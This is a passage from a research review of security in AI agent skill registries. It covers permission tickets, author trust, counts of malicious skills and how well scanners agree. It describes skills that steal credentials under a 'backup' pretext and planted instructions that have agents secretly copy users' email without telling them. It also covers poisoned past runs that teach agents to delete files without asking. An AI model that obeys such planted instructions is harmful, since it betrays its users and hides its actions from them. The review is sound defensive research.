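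This design can stop an attack that an allowlist misses. Gao and colleagues give the example of a skill that emails a report to the recipient named in the task. A malicious version also emails the user's credentials to the same recipient. The allowlist accepts both messages because they go to an approved address. With a ticket, the report uses up the one permitted message, so the gate blocks the second. In tests on the agents OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, an allowlist let through 75% of the attacks that the agents attempted, and the tickets let through none.

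| Design | Source | Reported protection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard | Pan and colleagues | successful context-dependent attacks fell from 35.3% to 20.7% | 6.5 points fewer tasks completed, 24.7% more text processed by the model |
| SkillFortify | Bhardwaj | caught about 250 of 270 malicious skills | no benign skills flagged |
| SkillScope | Wu and colleagues | 88.56% fewer over-privileged actions | no loss of legitimate tasks |
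| RuntimeTickets | Gao and colleagues | no attempted attack succeeded | no benign run blocked |

These results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The perfect score for RuntimeTickets also calls for some caution. The researchers deliberately made the comparison hard for the allowlist by using approved addresses to stand in for the destinations that attackers chose most often. They also specified the recipient and expected result of each task in advance, which is much easier for "send this report to Anna" than for "sort out my inbox". In the tests, legitimate results were unencrypted and the attacks were encrypted, so the gate could separate them by holding back anything it couldn't read. Most real traffic is encrypted, so a real deployment would have to decrypt it or find another way to check the content.

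### Where limits run out

Some skills need so much access that little remains to restrict. Pan and colleagues describe a skill for building web apps that fetches pages, installs packages, calls outside services, edits source code and runs programs. A manifest that permits all this also permits most of what an attacker would want to do. Some ordinary tools also need exemptions. For example, some database programs can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, and a user who exempts such a program gives it full access to the computer.

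Supporters can reply that few skills need broad powers. Of the 1,260 that Pan and colleagues examined, 476 contained no explicit instruction to act on a file, website or other protected resource, and the rest involved an average of 1.8 kinds of resource. Most skills can therefore be tightly limited, and reviewers can concentrate on the exceptions. This is a good reply, although the number of kinds of resource is a rough measure of danger. A coding skill may need only source code, which could be the most valuable thing a company owns.

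Stolen data can also leave through a channel that the user has approved. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the name of a website, without looking inside encrypted traffic. If a developer allows a code-hosting site so that the agent can download packages, the proxy can't tell a download from an upload to a stranger's account on the same site. SkillGuard had a similar problem with an email skill that forwarded the user's whole inbox to an outside address "for monitoring", because forwarding needs the same permissions as sending an ordinary email.

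Claude Code can partly protect passwords and access keys by giving a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of the real key. The proxy inserts the key only when a request goes to an approved site, so a script can use the key without holding it and cannot copy it. This feature is optional and requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, and on a Mac it blocks credential files completely. It does not protect documents, because the agent has to read them to work on them. For documents, the best available protection is a check like the one in RuntimeTickets, which covers what the agent is sending as well as where.

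Limiting an agent's powers does even less to stop attacks that corrupt the work itself. In Pan and colleagues' tests, one skill had the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document the user had asked it to edit. The agent used only the permissions that any editing task requires. Of the 76 attacks that Schmotz and colleagues counted by type, 19 involved bias or manipulation of this general kind, second only to the 26 that stole data. To prevent the harm, a user would have to notice the changes or avoid the skill.

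All of these measures also need someone to decide what the agent may do. A company with a security team can write a policy, set the list of allowed websites and require the sandbox on every computer. A person using an agent at home usually has no policy about backup servers, so the agent can check the pptx skill only against the user's answer to a prompt.

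## The view that skills should come only from known authors

The third response is to import very few skills, which avoids most decisions about what a skill may do. Anthropic advises using only skills from trusted sources, meaning those "you created yourself or obtained from Anthropic". Taken literally, this rules out almost everything in the registries, including skills from other large software companies. Anthropic also advises reviewing every file in a skill, even the images.

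The main argument for this view is that knowing an author provides evidence about intent that the files may not contain. A scanner can report that a skill uploads documents, but a colleague who wrote the skill can explain why. The restriction also leaves fewer skills to review. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends reading a third-party skill in full, including its scripts and everything it links to, and checking each part against the skill's stated purpose. People are more likely to do that for five skills than for fifty.

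Some practitioners go further. The consultancy Rubinlake recommends that companies build a small skill library of their own and not treat community skills as a supply chain yet. Hoppe (2026) retraced an experiment in which the security firm AIR got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces and then changed a web page the skill relied on. His *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* ends with the advice "Trust Only Yourself" and recommends writing one's own skills.

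A company with many employees can instead keep an internal collection. In Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, every skill has a named owner and a record of its version, dependencies and latest test results. Someone other than the author reads all the files, runs the scripts in a sandbox and lists the commands the agent would use. Colleagues' skills, outside skills and updates all go through the same review. Anthropic also recommends pinning versions, because otherwise anyone in the workspace who uploads a new version immediately changes what the company's agents do. A registry does something similar, but an internal reviewer knows the company and could ask whether the "our central server" in the pptx skill exists.

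### What people go by when they install

Most people who install a public skill don't know its author, so they have to judge it by other signs. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) draws on a psychological theory that people rely on cues such as popularity when they lack the motivation or ability to judge something directly. Few developers have time to inspect all the software they use, and skills also attract users who can't read code.

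Download counts can be faked. Early in 2026, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln used a flaw in the skill registry to give his skill more than 4,000 false downloads. The skill contained a backdoor that he had made harmless. According to The Stack, a technology news site, it reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the test.

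In March, another security firm found a second flaw. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how its researchers used it to add thousands of downloads to a test skill for managing email and calendars, which moved the skill to first place in its category. They then counted about 3,900 runs in six days from more than 50 cities, though one user could account for many runs. An OpenClaw agent asked to choose a skill for the same purpose picked theirs because of its high score, which ClawHub calculated partly from downloads. ClawHub fixed the flaw within a day.

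Neither test had a comparison group, so it's unclear how many people the number itself persuaded. In a controlled experiment on new Python packages, Shen and Sood added GitHub stars to 100 randomly chosen packages, buying 50 stars each for 25 of them. In a second experiment, they raised the median download count from about 20 to 100. Neither change had a detectable effect on real downloads over the next three months. Ranking most likely explains the difference. ClawHub showed skills with more downloads higher in its search results, so people saw Silverfort's skill first, while Shen and Sood kept their changes too small to make a package trend. They caution that a stronger manipulation might work, and that even one organization adopting a malicious package could matter.

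Familiar names and official-looking labels are also easy to copy. According to ramimac.me, anyone can call a skill "verified" or "official", and whether anyone checks depends on the marketplace. Two authors can even give their skills the same name. When Clawdbot changed its name, impersonators took over its old accounts within hours. ClawKit, a third-party directory, lists O'Reilly's demonstration skill *What Would Elon Do?* as "Official Verified", although the skill exists to show that such signals can mislead. *Skilldex* (2026), another registry, reserves "verified" for skills that Anthropic itself has published, because its designers expect ratings and promotion ladders to lose their meaning over time. That label is hard to fake, but it doesn't help users tell other authors apart.

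A passed-scan badge means that certain scanners didn't find enough in one version of a skill to block it. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that were available on ClawHub despite its scanners.

A skill's presence in a well-known repository is also weak grounds for trusting it. Half the SKILL.md files on GitHub are exact copies, so the repository's owner may not have written the skill or even read it. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the files' change histories to work out which repositories copied from which, and found that stars were almost useless for identifying the main sources. Reviewing the 100 repositories that Seddik's model ranked highest would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, against 0.5% for the 100 with the most stars. "High-risk" here means that a skill has powerful capabilities, such as bundled programs, not that it is malicious. The method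 is better at finding where copies spread from than who wrote the original. In a check against records kept by installation tools, it identified the recorded source only 26.7% of the time.

### Honest authors and faulty skills

Knowing who wrote a skill helps mainly against malice. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found no evidence of malicious behavior in popular skills on skills.sh, but up to 9% of them had weaknesses an attacker could use, such as access keys written into the files. The researchers recommend checking even official skills for such weaknesses. Agents also reproduce code examples from skills, so an insecure example could easily end up in a program the user is building.

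Skills also go out of date as the software they describe changes. Seddik found that only 20.9% of copied skills pick up a later edit at their source, whereas an earlier study found that copied code files pick up security fixes in 47% to 84% of cases. So even if a careful author corrects a mistake, most copies may keep it. Marketplace listings can also be out of date, and *Context Matters* (2026) counted 21,800 skills that were still listed after their files had disappeared from their repositories.

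Some skills just give bad advice for the task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without skills that people had selected for them. On 13 tasks the agents did worse with the skills. Some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, some replaced a better method the agent would have used, and some directed the agent to a program it couldn't debug. In each case the author had described one correct way of working without explaining when it applied.

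Faults like these are hardest to notice in an unfamiliar field. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a study that measures a hundred cells from each of three mice. An agent may treat these as 300 independent samples when there are only three. The code runs, and the result looks far more certain than it should. A statistician would catch this, but someone who installed a statistics skill because they don't know statistics can hardly tell whether the skill prevents the mistake or causes it. Reading every file wouldn't help them much. Knowing the author may not help either, because a company can be honest and famous without knowing how to analyze mouse experiments.

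### What imported skills are worth

Avoiding other people's skills also means giving up some performance, and SkillsBench gives some idea of how much. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and agent program on the 87 tasks, most of which would take a specialist at least an hour, and checked each attempt with automatic tests. With the curated skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, though long, comprehensive skills added almost nothing.

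The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know most of the usual procedures. This weakens the case for users writing their own skills, because an expert's skill is most useful in fields the model knows poorly, and many users know too little about those fields to write one.

However, these were good skills that people had matched to each task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, argue that this makes skills look better than they are. For example, one task asks for the days on which certain river stations flooded, and its three skills together provide the data service, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Li and colleagues screen out skills that leak a solution, but the line between expertise and an answer isn't sharp. Liu, Ji and colleagues removed the curated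 skills and had agents search 34,198 public ones instead. The table gives the share of SkillsBench tasks each model passed.

| Model | No skills | Public skills the agent found | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 38.4% | 51.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | 19.8% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.5% | 19.7% | 31.6% |

Public skills helped the strongest model a little and slightly hurt the other two, which seem to have wasted effort on irrelevant instructions. This suggests that someone who ignored the registries and kept a few well-chosen skills would lose little.

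The public collection was more useful when the agent adapted the skills it found. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, Opus 4.6's pass rate rose from 57.7% to 65.5% when it searched the collection and rewrote the skills for each task. Newer, stronger models may choose skills better or need them less.

### Skills that a model writes for itself

Someone who imports no skills doesn't have to write every one by hand. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to record in a skill what worked and what went wrong during a task. In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues tested a quicker version of this by having three agents write skills before attempting each task. The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills at all. They never found some of the skills they had written, and others were confidently wrong. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task.

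That test gave the models little chance, though. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agent writes its skill only after seeing the task and uses it immediately, with no time to test it. *FinSkillBench* (2026) was similarly strict, with a limit of 12 turns on investment tasks, and also found that one attempt was usually not enough. It left open whether skills that an agent keeps, tests and corrects over time would do better.

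By October 2026 there was good evidence that skills revised by an agent can match human-curated ones. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried out each skill on automatically scored tasks, worked out why attempts failed, and wrote up to four revised versions. A separate reviewer rejected revisions that made no substantive change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% of 83 SkillsBench tasks with the resulting skills, compared with 56.4% with the human-curated ones. The agent had also improved its own instructions for revising skills. Without that step, the score was 55.9%, about level with the human-curated skills.

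So a model's own skills can now match or beat imported ones, at least where a program can check the outcome. A company could build such checks for a report it produces every week, but building them for a one-off analysis probably wouldn't be worth the trouble.

An agent can learn harmful behavior from its own past work. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds no malicious instructions. The attacker selects successful past runs in which a certain action was appropriate and presents that action as the reason they succeeded. The agent then writes a skill that recommends the action in general, including where it does harm. For example, it might learn to delete old files without asking, which is fine in a temporary folder but harmful in an archive.

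Zhang and colleagues report a 95.71% success rate. Every run they used had completed its task correctly, so checking the runs one at a time would find nothing wrong. The attacker needs some control over which runs the agent learns from, and a person working alone may never face such an attacker. But an agent could plausibly learn the same kind of false lesson by accident if its past tasks were too similar.

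### A curated library with published scans

Scientific Agent Skills, the library that Kassis and colleagues maintain at the company K-Dense, is a middle option between using strangers' skills and writing one's own. In late August 2026 it held 163 skills for research, from genomics to study design. The team wrote 131 of them, usually starting from a model's draft that a person reviewed. A third-party scanner runs on the library every week, and the team publishes the results.

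The August results listed 147 skills as safe and 988 findings, 34 of them critical. Three rules produced 28 of the critical findings. They flag skills that both read a setting from the computer and contact the network. A skill does this when it uses a researcher's own access key to query a scientific database, so the team treats the pattern as a common false alarm. The team checked the 33 critical findings from a July scan and concluded that none was valid, but it had not yet checked the August ones. A user who saw only the number 34 might reasonably avoid the library. The published triage lets users check the team's reasoning, although the team is judging its own work.

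Even here, users who know who runs the library may not know who wrote each skill. Outside contributors wrote 24 of the skills, 4 came from Anthropic's public collection, and 4 name no author. Kassis and colleagues acknowledge that community contributions may get less review, and K-Dense warns users that "I trusted the repo" is no substitute for looking at what they install. The library's automated checks cover things like formatting and whether scripts parse, but they can't establish that a scientific procedure is correct. Kassis and colleagues also haven't tested whether the library as a whole improves research.

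The warnings about proper use don't always reach the agent. The team rules out certain uses, such as diagnosing individual patients, in the library's general description. But an agent loads a skill's own SKILL.md, not the general description, and Kassis and colleagues could confirm an explicit limit on use in only 5 of the 9 clinical and regulatory skills.

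## How many published skills are dangerous

How strict users and companies should be with third-party skills depends partly on how many are harmful. Published estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from more than a third to about one in 600. The estimates differ mostly because researchers counted different things as dangerous, and partly because they looked in different places at different times.

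### ClawHavoc

In early 2026, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security firm Koi, had his OpenClaw agent audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and he checked each finding himself. Koi (2026) reported 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The skills posed as tools that people were already looking for. In Koi's breakdown, 111 offered help with cryptocurrency, such as tracking wallets, and 57 offered to summarize or download YouTube videos. Another 29 had names that matched or resembled that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, so people who mistyped it could install one of them by accident.

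Nearly all of the malicious skills had professional-looking documentation that told users to install a "prerequisite" helper program before the skill would work. The helper recorded keystrokes on Windows, and on a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer copies saved passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The trick worked because installing a helper is a normal part of setting up software. The malware was also outside the skill's own files, so a check of those files could easily miss it.

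The six skills outside the campaign worked in other ways. In two skills for betting on prediction markets, the attacker hid a backdoor among hundreds of lines of apparently working code, and an ordinary search triggered it. A weather skill sent the agent's settings file, where users keep their access keys, to an outsider.

By February 16, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, more than double its earlier count, but their share of all skills had fallen from 12% to about 8%. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners.

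Other firms examined ClawHub in the same weeks and found quite different shares of malicious skills. Bitdefender, a security company, estimated that about 17% of the skills it analyzed carried malicious payloads, according to Unit 42. In its February 5 scan, Snyk confirmed only 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%. Koi had given ClawHub its list for removal, so some of the skills may have been removed before Snyk's scan. Snyk also counted only cases that a person had confirmed. Its scanner flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, which is close to Koi's share, so the two firms may have seen much the same registry but used different criteria for calling a skill malicious.

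### Careless authors and malicious ones

The highest estimates include weaknesses as well as attacks. Snyk found at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills, or 36.8%, and a critical one in 534, or 13.4%. These flaws include access keys that an author left in the text and skills that fetch web pages, which an attacker could fill with instructions. Fetching pages is often a skill's whole purpose. In its headline, Snyk calls all 1,467 "malicious payloads", about 19 times the number it confirmed as malicious.

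An often-quoted figure of 26.1% has the same limitation. It comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, a study of 31,132 skills. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, a later paper by Liu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the first study, explains that the 26.1% are skills with potentially risky patterns. The earlier method could not tell malice from a developer's mistake, or confirm that the suspicious code would ever run.

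Weaknesses matter too, since an attacker can exploit an honest author's skill. But counting risky patterns can overstate the number of real weaknesses. Snyk's scanner reported secrets, such as passwords or keys, in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills. One of the "secrets" in Snyk's own example is the password to a malicious archive, which the attacker shared so that people could open it. *Context Matters*, which collected 238,180 skills from three registries and GitHub, tested the credentials it found where it could, and only 12 of them worked. The two studies covered different collections, and some keys had probably expired or could not be tested. Even so, most of the secrets that scanners report seem to be useless to a thief.

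### Skills that researchers confirmed as malicious

Liu and colleagues started with 98,380 skills on skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026. A program searched them for 14 patterns, such as collecting passwords or concealing code, and a language model read the instructions. This left 4,287 suspicious skills, which the researchers ran to separate the malicious ones from the careless ones.

The researchers installed each suspect skill in a sealed container with fake passwords and keys, then used it several times while recording its network traffic and the files it opened. They found suspicious behavior in 762 skills. Two researchers reviewed these separately and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools whose normal behavior looks suspicious, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defenses.

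The count of 157 is too low for several reasons. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, so they would have missed unfamiliar kinds of attack. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, and some malware does nothing harmful when it detects a test environment.

Liu and colleagues tried to measure part of the shortfall by rereading 413 of the suspects they had not confirmed. About 8 were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, which would mean roughly 80 more among all the unconfirmed suspects and a total share of about 0.24%. But 93% of the sample contained triggers that the test never set off. If all of those suspects were attacks, the share would be around 4%. That is almost certainly too high, because untriggered code is often a feature the test didn't use. The true share for these two registries is therefore above 0.16%, and probably much closer to that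 than to 4%.

The count may also include a skill that was never meant to hurt anyone. One of the 157 is a copy of a PowerPoint skill with three added lines that upload the user's files under the pretext of a backup, much like the pptx skill in Schmotz and colleagues' benchmark. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same skill and cites a public repository named "promptinject-agent-skills" for it, which sounds like a research demonstration. A crawler that indexes GitHub will pick up such demonstrations too.

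Zhao and colleagues collected 66,157 skills from ClawHub on April 20. Their program translates a skill's written instructions into simple code-like steps, joins them to any bundled scripts, and traces where data goes, so it can connect an instruction to run a backup script with the line in the script that sends the file to a stranger. The program flagged 2,473 skills. The researchers then had an agent use each one in a sealed environment with fake credentials, reviewed the evidence by hand, and confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95% of the collection.

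The researchers did not treat a failed test as proof that a skill was safe, since an agent may refuse to use a skill. But they, too, ran only the candidates. The program found about 95% of a separate set of 117 known malicious skills, and it would presumably do worse on attacks its designers did not anticipate.

The largest sample comes from the antivirus company ESET (2026), which analyzed 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May. It found 25,000 suspicious skills and more than 3,000 (about 0.3%) malicious ones. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports a sharp rise in malicious skills, from about 600 at the start of the period. The malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%, however, because the number of skills ESET scanned grew from 60,000 to nearly 900,000 in the same months, according to the email company Paubox. ESET's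 count also includes some tools that people openly offer to criminals, which endanger others more than the person who installs them.

| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984, February 2026 | any security flaw | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | risky patterns | about 8,100 | 26.1% |
| Snyk | 3,984, February 2026 | a critical flaw | 534 | 13.4% |
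| Koi | 2,857, early February 2026 | malicious skills | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi | over 10,700, mid-February 2026 | malicious skills | 824 | under 7.7% |
| Snyk | 3,984, February 2026 | malicious skills a person confirmed | 76 | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157, April 2026 | malicious skills, after test runs and review | 627 | 0.95% |
| ESET | 900,000, March to May 2026 | skills blocked as malicious | over 3,000 | about 0.3% |
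| Liu and colleagues | 98,380, January 2026 | malicious skills, after test runs and review | 157 | 0.16% |

The three largest studies that tried to count only malicious skills put the share at roughly one in 600 to one in 100. ClawHub has a higher share than the other registries, probably because anyone can upload to it and many of its users connect their agents to wallets and messages. SkillsMP and skills.rest index GitHub files that serve all sorts of purposes, so malicious skills make up a smaller share of their listings.

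The shares in the table all date from May or earlier. Two sources from the autumn have newer numbers, but neither gives the share of all skills that are dangerous. The 487 repositories in the November campaign show the reach of only one operation. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), from October, analyzes 35,878 submitted skills, which are not a random sample of what a user would find in a registry.

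### A few publishers behind most of the count

A few accounts published a large share of the malicious skills found so far. In February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious skills found within a few days. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that one account, hightower6eu, had published more than 300 of them. The same account published 354 of the 627 malicious skills in Zhao and colleagues' April collection, and a second account published 198. Together, the two accounts published 88% of that collection.

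Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on the other registries, where one actor made 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills (54.1%). Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, in fields from finance to healthcare, and all shared the same 26 lines of text. In those lines, the actor assured users that the skill would never transmit their credentials, but the skill installed a program from the actor's server.

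Without these three mass publishers, the share of malicious skills would be about 0.11% in Zhao and colleagues' collection and 0.07% in Liu and colleagues'. The two headline figures differ by a factor of six, but the background rate in both places is roughly one in a thousand. One person with a script can multiply a registry's malicious share in a week, and a moderator can undo it as quickly by banning the account. This supports using central checks against mass-produced attacks. The 75 skills that remain in the ClawHub set are a harder test for those checks.

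The attackers also have different goals. Liu and colleagues sort most of the 157 skills into two types. Data Thieves (110 skills) download and run an outside program, usually to steal passwords and keys. Agent Hijackers (16 skills) try to override the agent's instructions. One email skill had the agent secretly copy messages to the attacker and told it not to ask the user or mention it. Another forbade the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions. Only eight skills used both types of attack. A few fit neither type, including one that routed all of the user's exchanges with Claude through the attacker's server.

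Attackers have since found ways to make money without stealing passwords. Of the five skills that Unit 42 found unblocked on ClawHub, one posed as a neutral adviser on banks and brokers but always recommended links that earned its author money. Another had many users' agents pool cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new coin before everyone else. A study could count the first as malicious or merely as undisclosed advertising, depending on its definition, and a program built to look for stolen keys would probably miss both.

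Registries usually remove the skills that researchers report. Liu and colleagues reported all 157, and 147 were gone within 30 days. By July 15, only 23 of Zhao and colleagues' 627 were still identifiable on ClawHub, and all 23 were labeled malicious or suspicious. Removal is easier when a few accounts publish many of the skills, and banning two accounts would explain 552 of the removals.

These rates cover only skills that somebody had already detected, so they can't show how long an undetected one survives. Removal is also incomplete. Trend Micro, another security company, found code from skills that ClawHub had taken down still in ClawHub's GitHub repository, and the same skills were also on SkillsMP and skills.sh.

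Leftovers like these make the counts harder to interpret. ClawHub's users had known about hightower6eu since February, and Unit 42 reports that the registry removed the early campaigns' skills or marked them as malicious, so many of the 627 may no longer have been installable when Zhao and colleagues collected them. If so, 0.95% is a fair estimate of the share of published skills that were malicious, but it overstates the share among skills a user could have installed that day.

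### The case that the danger is overstated

The registries' own labels give the most alarming impression. *Context Matters* reports that ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills, skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory, a smaller registry, 6%. Most of this variation probably reflects differences between the scanners, which often disagree about the same skill. The flags also seem too common to indicate malice, since more than half of the skills.sh repositories with over 1,000 stars contained at least one flagged skill.

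The researchers argue that scanners raise false alarms because they check each skill on its own. A skill that reads access keys and contacts a server looks suspicious by itself but ordinary in the repository of the company that runs the server. To test this, they took cases that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had rated as serious, which gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository. They left out ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub repository, and drew a random sample from the rest.

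A language model reviewed the 2,887 sampled cases whose repositories could be copied, judging whether each skill matched the surrounding project and whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 of them, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

The 0.52% is the share of flagged cases that this test confirmed, not the share of all skills. It is easy to misread because it falls among the shares in the table above. The share of all skills could be much lower if nearly all the unflagged ones are safe, but the study can't establish that because nobody checked them in this way.

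The sceptics are right that a flag is weak evidence of malice. In the other studies, Liu and colleagues confirmed 3.7% of their suspected skills as malicious, and Zhao and colleagues about 25% of theirs. Reporting the number of flagged skills as the number of malicious ones exaggerates the count at least several times, and perhaps more than a hundredfold.

The remaining danger may be larger than 15 cases in 2,887. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could build a plausible repository around a malicious skill. This would take little effort, because an attacker can copy a real project or have a language model write one. To save money, the test also showed the model at most 200 lines of the skill's main file and the project's description, plus 100 lines from each of up to three other files, so it would have missed an attack further down.

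Context can mislead even when the repository is real. A malicious skill in one of the legitimate repositories that the November attackers broke into would have matched its surroundings, and the project's good history would have counted in its favor. The method is most useful for clearing honest developers of false accusations, but it is least reliable when an attacker has taken over an honest developer's account.

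Two people also reviewed 20 randomly chosen repositories from the flagged set for the study, and both judged all 18 that were still available to be benign. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because even if one in ten of the flagged repositories had been malicious, a sample of 18 would contain none about 15% of the time. The study also excludes ClawHub, the registry where the largest known campaign took place. Its conclusion therefore applies mainly to skills that developers keep on GitHub, where Liu and colleagues also found few attacks.

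### Installations and victims

The share of skills that are dangerous is a poor measure of how often people install one, since most skills have few users. Of 62,219 skills on skills.sh that *Context Matters* examined, only 755 had more than 1,000 installations, and Snyk's critical-level detectors flagged none of the site's top 100. If attackers' skills were as obscure as most others, well under one in a hundred installations would be of a malicious skill. This is a guess, because none of the counts above weights skills by installations.

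However, attackers try to make their skills popular. They imitate names that people search for, and download counts are easy to inflate. One popular malicious skill can do more harm than hundreds that nobody finds. In August 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs described a campaign on skills.sh in which attackers cloned existing skills and waited until the clones were popular before adding instructions to steal credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations. In a study of prevalence, that family would add only a few skills to a total of many thousands.

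The 1.7 million figure is the number of installations, not people. A developer who installs several skills from the family on two computers adds to the total each time, and an automated system that sets up a new machine for every job may do the same. Some installations probably happened before the attackers added the harmful instructions, although a later update could have installed them. Zenity could not say how many people the attack had harmed.

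Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, that the security firm AIR said its test skill had reached 26,000 agents. AIR had made the skill harmless, so the number shows how many agents a stranger's skill can get into but doesn't measure losses. The figure is also AIR's claim about its own experiment.

Research papers do mention real attacks, but some of their examples are not evidence of someone losing data to a skill they found in a registry. Liu and colleagues say attackers used a malicious skill in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, but their own reference list describes state-sponsored attackers using Claude Code with malicious MCP servers. They also cite ransomware delivered through a skill, which was a demonstration by the security firm Cato Networks.

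Indirect evidence suggests that some people fell victim to malicious skills. Unit 42 found that a server from the early ClawHub attacks was still active more than three months after researchers exposed it, and that new skills were directing agents to it. Criminals would have little reason to keep the server running if it never made money. No source gives a confirmed number of victims for ClawHavoc or the later campaigns. The thefts are hard to trace because a user may never connect an emptied wallet with a video tool they tried once, weeks earlier. Snyk says it does not assume that every malicious skill led to a successful break-in.

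## Whether a check before installation finds the dangerous ones

Somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 100 published skills is malicious, so a scanner has to find the few bad skills without flagging the many harmless ones. Most scanners do only one of these well. Some attackers also evade scanners by keeping a skill harmless until the scan is over.

### How scanners work

Zhao and colleagues tried several scanners on the PowerPoint skill that uploads the user's files under the pretext of a backup. The line in SKILL.md that has the agent run a backup script looks routine. The script sends whatever file it receives to an outside server, as many legitimate scripts do. The theft becomes clear only to someone who reads both the line and the script.

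The simplest scanners search a skill's files for patterns that suggest danger. They are fast, and a developer can see exactly why a rule fired. But the rules are the same whatever the skill is for. SkillFortify, Bhardwaj's scanner, classified the PowerPoint skill as harmless because none of its rules connected the instruction with the script.

VirusTotal relies mostly on the reputation of files and web addresses. This works well against malware that someone has already reported, but a newly written script or a sentence in SKILL.md has no reputation to check.

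Other scanners have a language model read the text and code and judge whether the skill's behavior fits its stated purpose. A model can recognize an attack that no rule describes, but text in the skill can mislead it, and the verdict depends on which model is used. When Zhao and colleagues ran Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard with five different models, its accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 88.5%. Three other model-based scanners either missed the PowerPoint skill or gave verdicts that varied with the model.

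SCS, the scanner that Zhao and colleagues built and ran on ClawHub, uses program analysis to trace how data moves through a program without running it. A language model first translates the written instructions into code-like steps from a short fixed list. SCS then joins these steps to the scripts and labels each piece of data by how trustworthy its source is, how sensitive it is, and which operations produced it. It then uses fixed rules to make most of its decisions. For example, if sensitive data reaches a step that sends something out, SCS reports a possible theft.

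This gives the language model a smaller role. The five models correctly translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of 400 test instructions from ClawHub skills. SCS's overall accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 88.9%, varying less than AI-Infra-Guard's. SCS can still miss actions that aren't on its list, or a secret stored under a name that doesn't identify it as one.

### How often scanners agree

ClawHub runs several scanners on every skill. Koc and colleagues compared the results of VirusTotal, a pattern search, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the catalog, but all three flagged only 468, or 0.69% of the catalog. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner.

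These numbers partly reflect how many skills SkillSpector flags. It flagged 32,856, compared with 5,225 for VirusTotal and 4,434 for the pattern search. All three could agree on at most the 4,434 skills that the pattern search flagged, or 6.6% of the catalog. SkillSpector also accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills that only one of the three flagged.

Still, the two stricter scanners don't agree much either. VirusTotal and the pattern search flagged 586 of the same skills. If each had flagged as many skills at random, they would have overlapped on about 340.

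Koc and colleagues think the scanners disagree because they look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub labeled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 that ClawHub labeled suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. These results are consistent with VirusTotal's antivirus engines finding bundled malware and SkillSpector finding skills with excessive or poorly disclosed powers.

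But these figures are not detection rates, because ClawHub's own automated reviewer, rather than anyone independent, decided which skills were malicious. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of the labels and read the scanners' reports first, so a VirusTotal hit may be the reason a skill was labeled "malicious". The researchers also work for the registry and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, and their conclusion that a registry needs several layers of checks supports the system ClawHub already had. They disclose most of this and warn against treating the labels as the truth.

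*Context Matters*, a study by researchers with no stake in a registry, found much the same on skills.sh when it compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills. Of those, only one scanner flagged 6,032, and all five flagged only 33.

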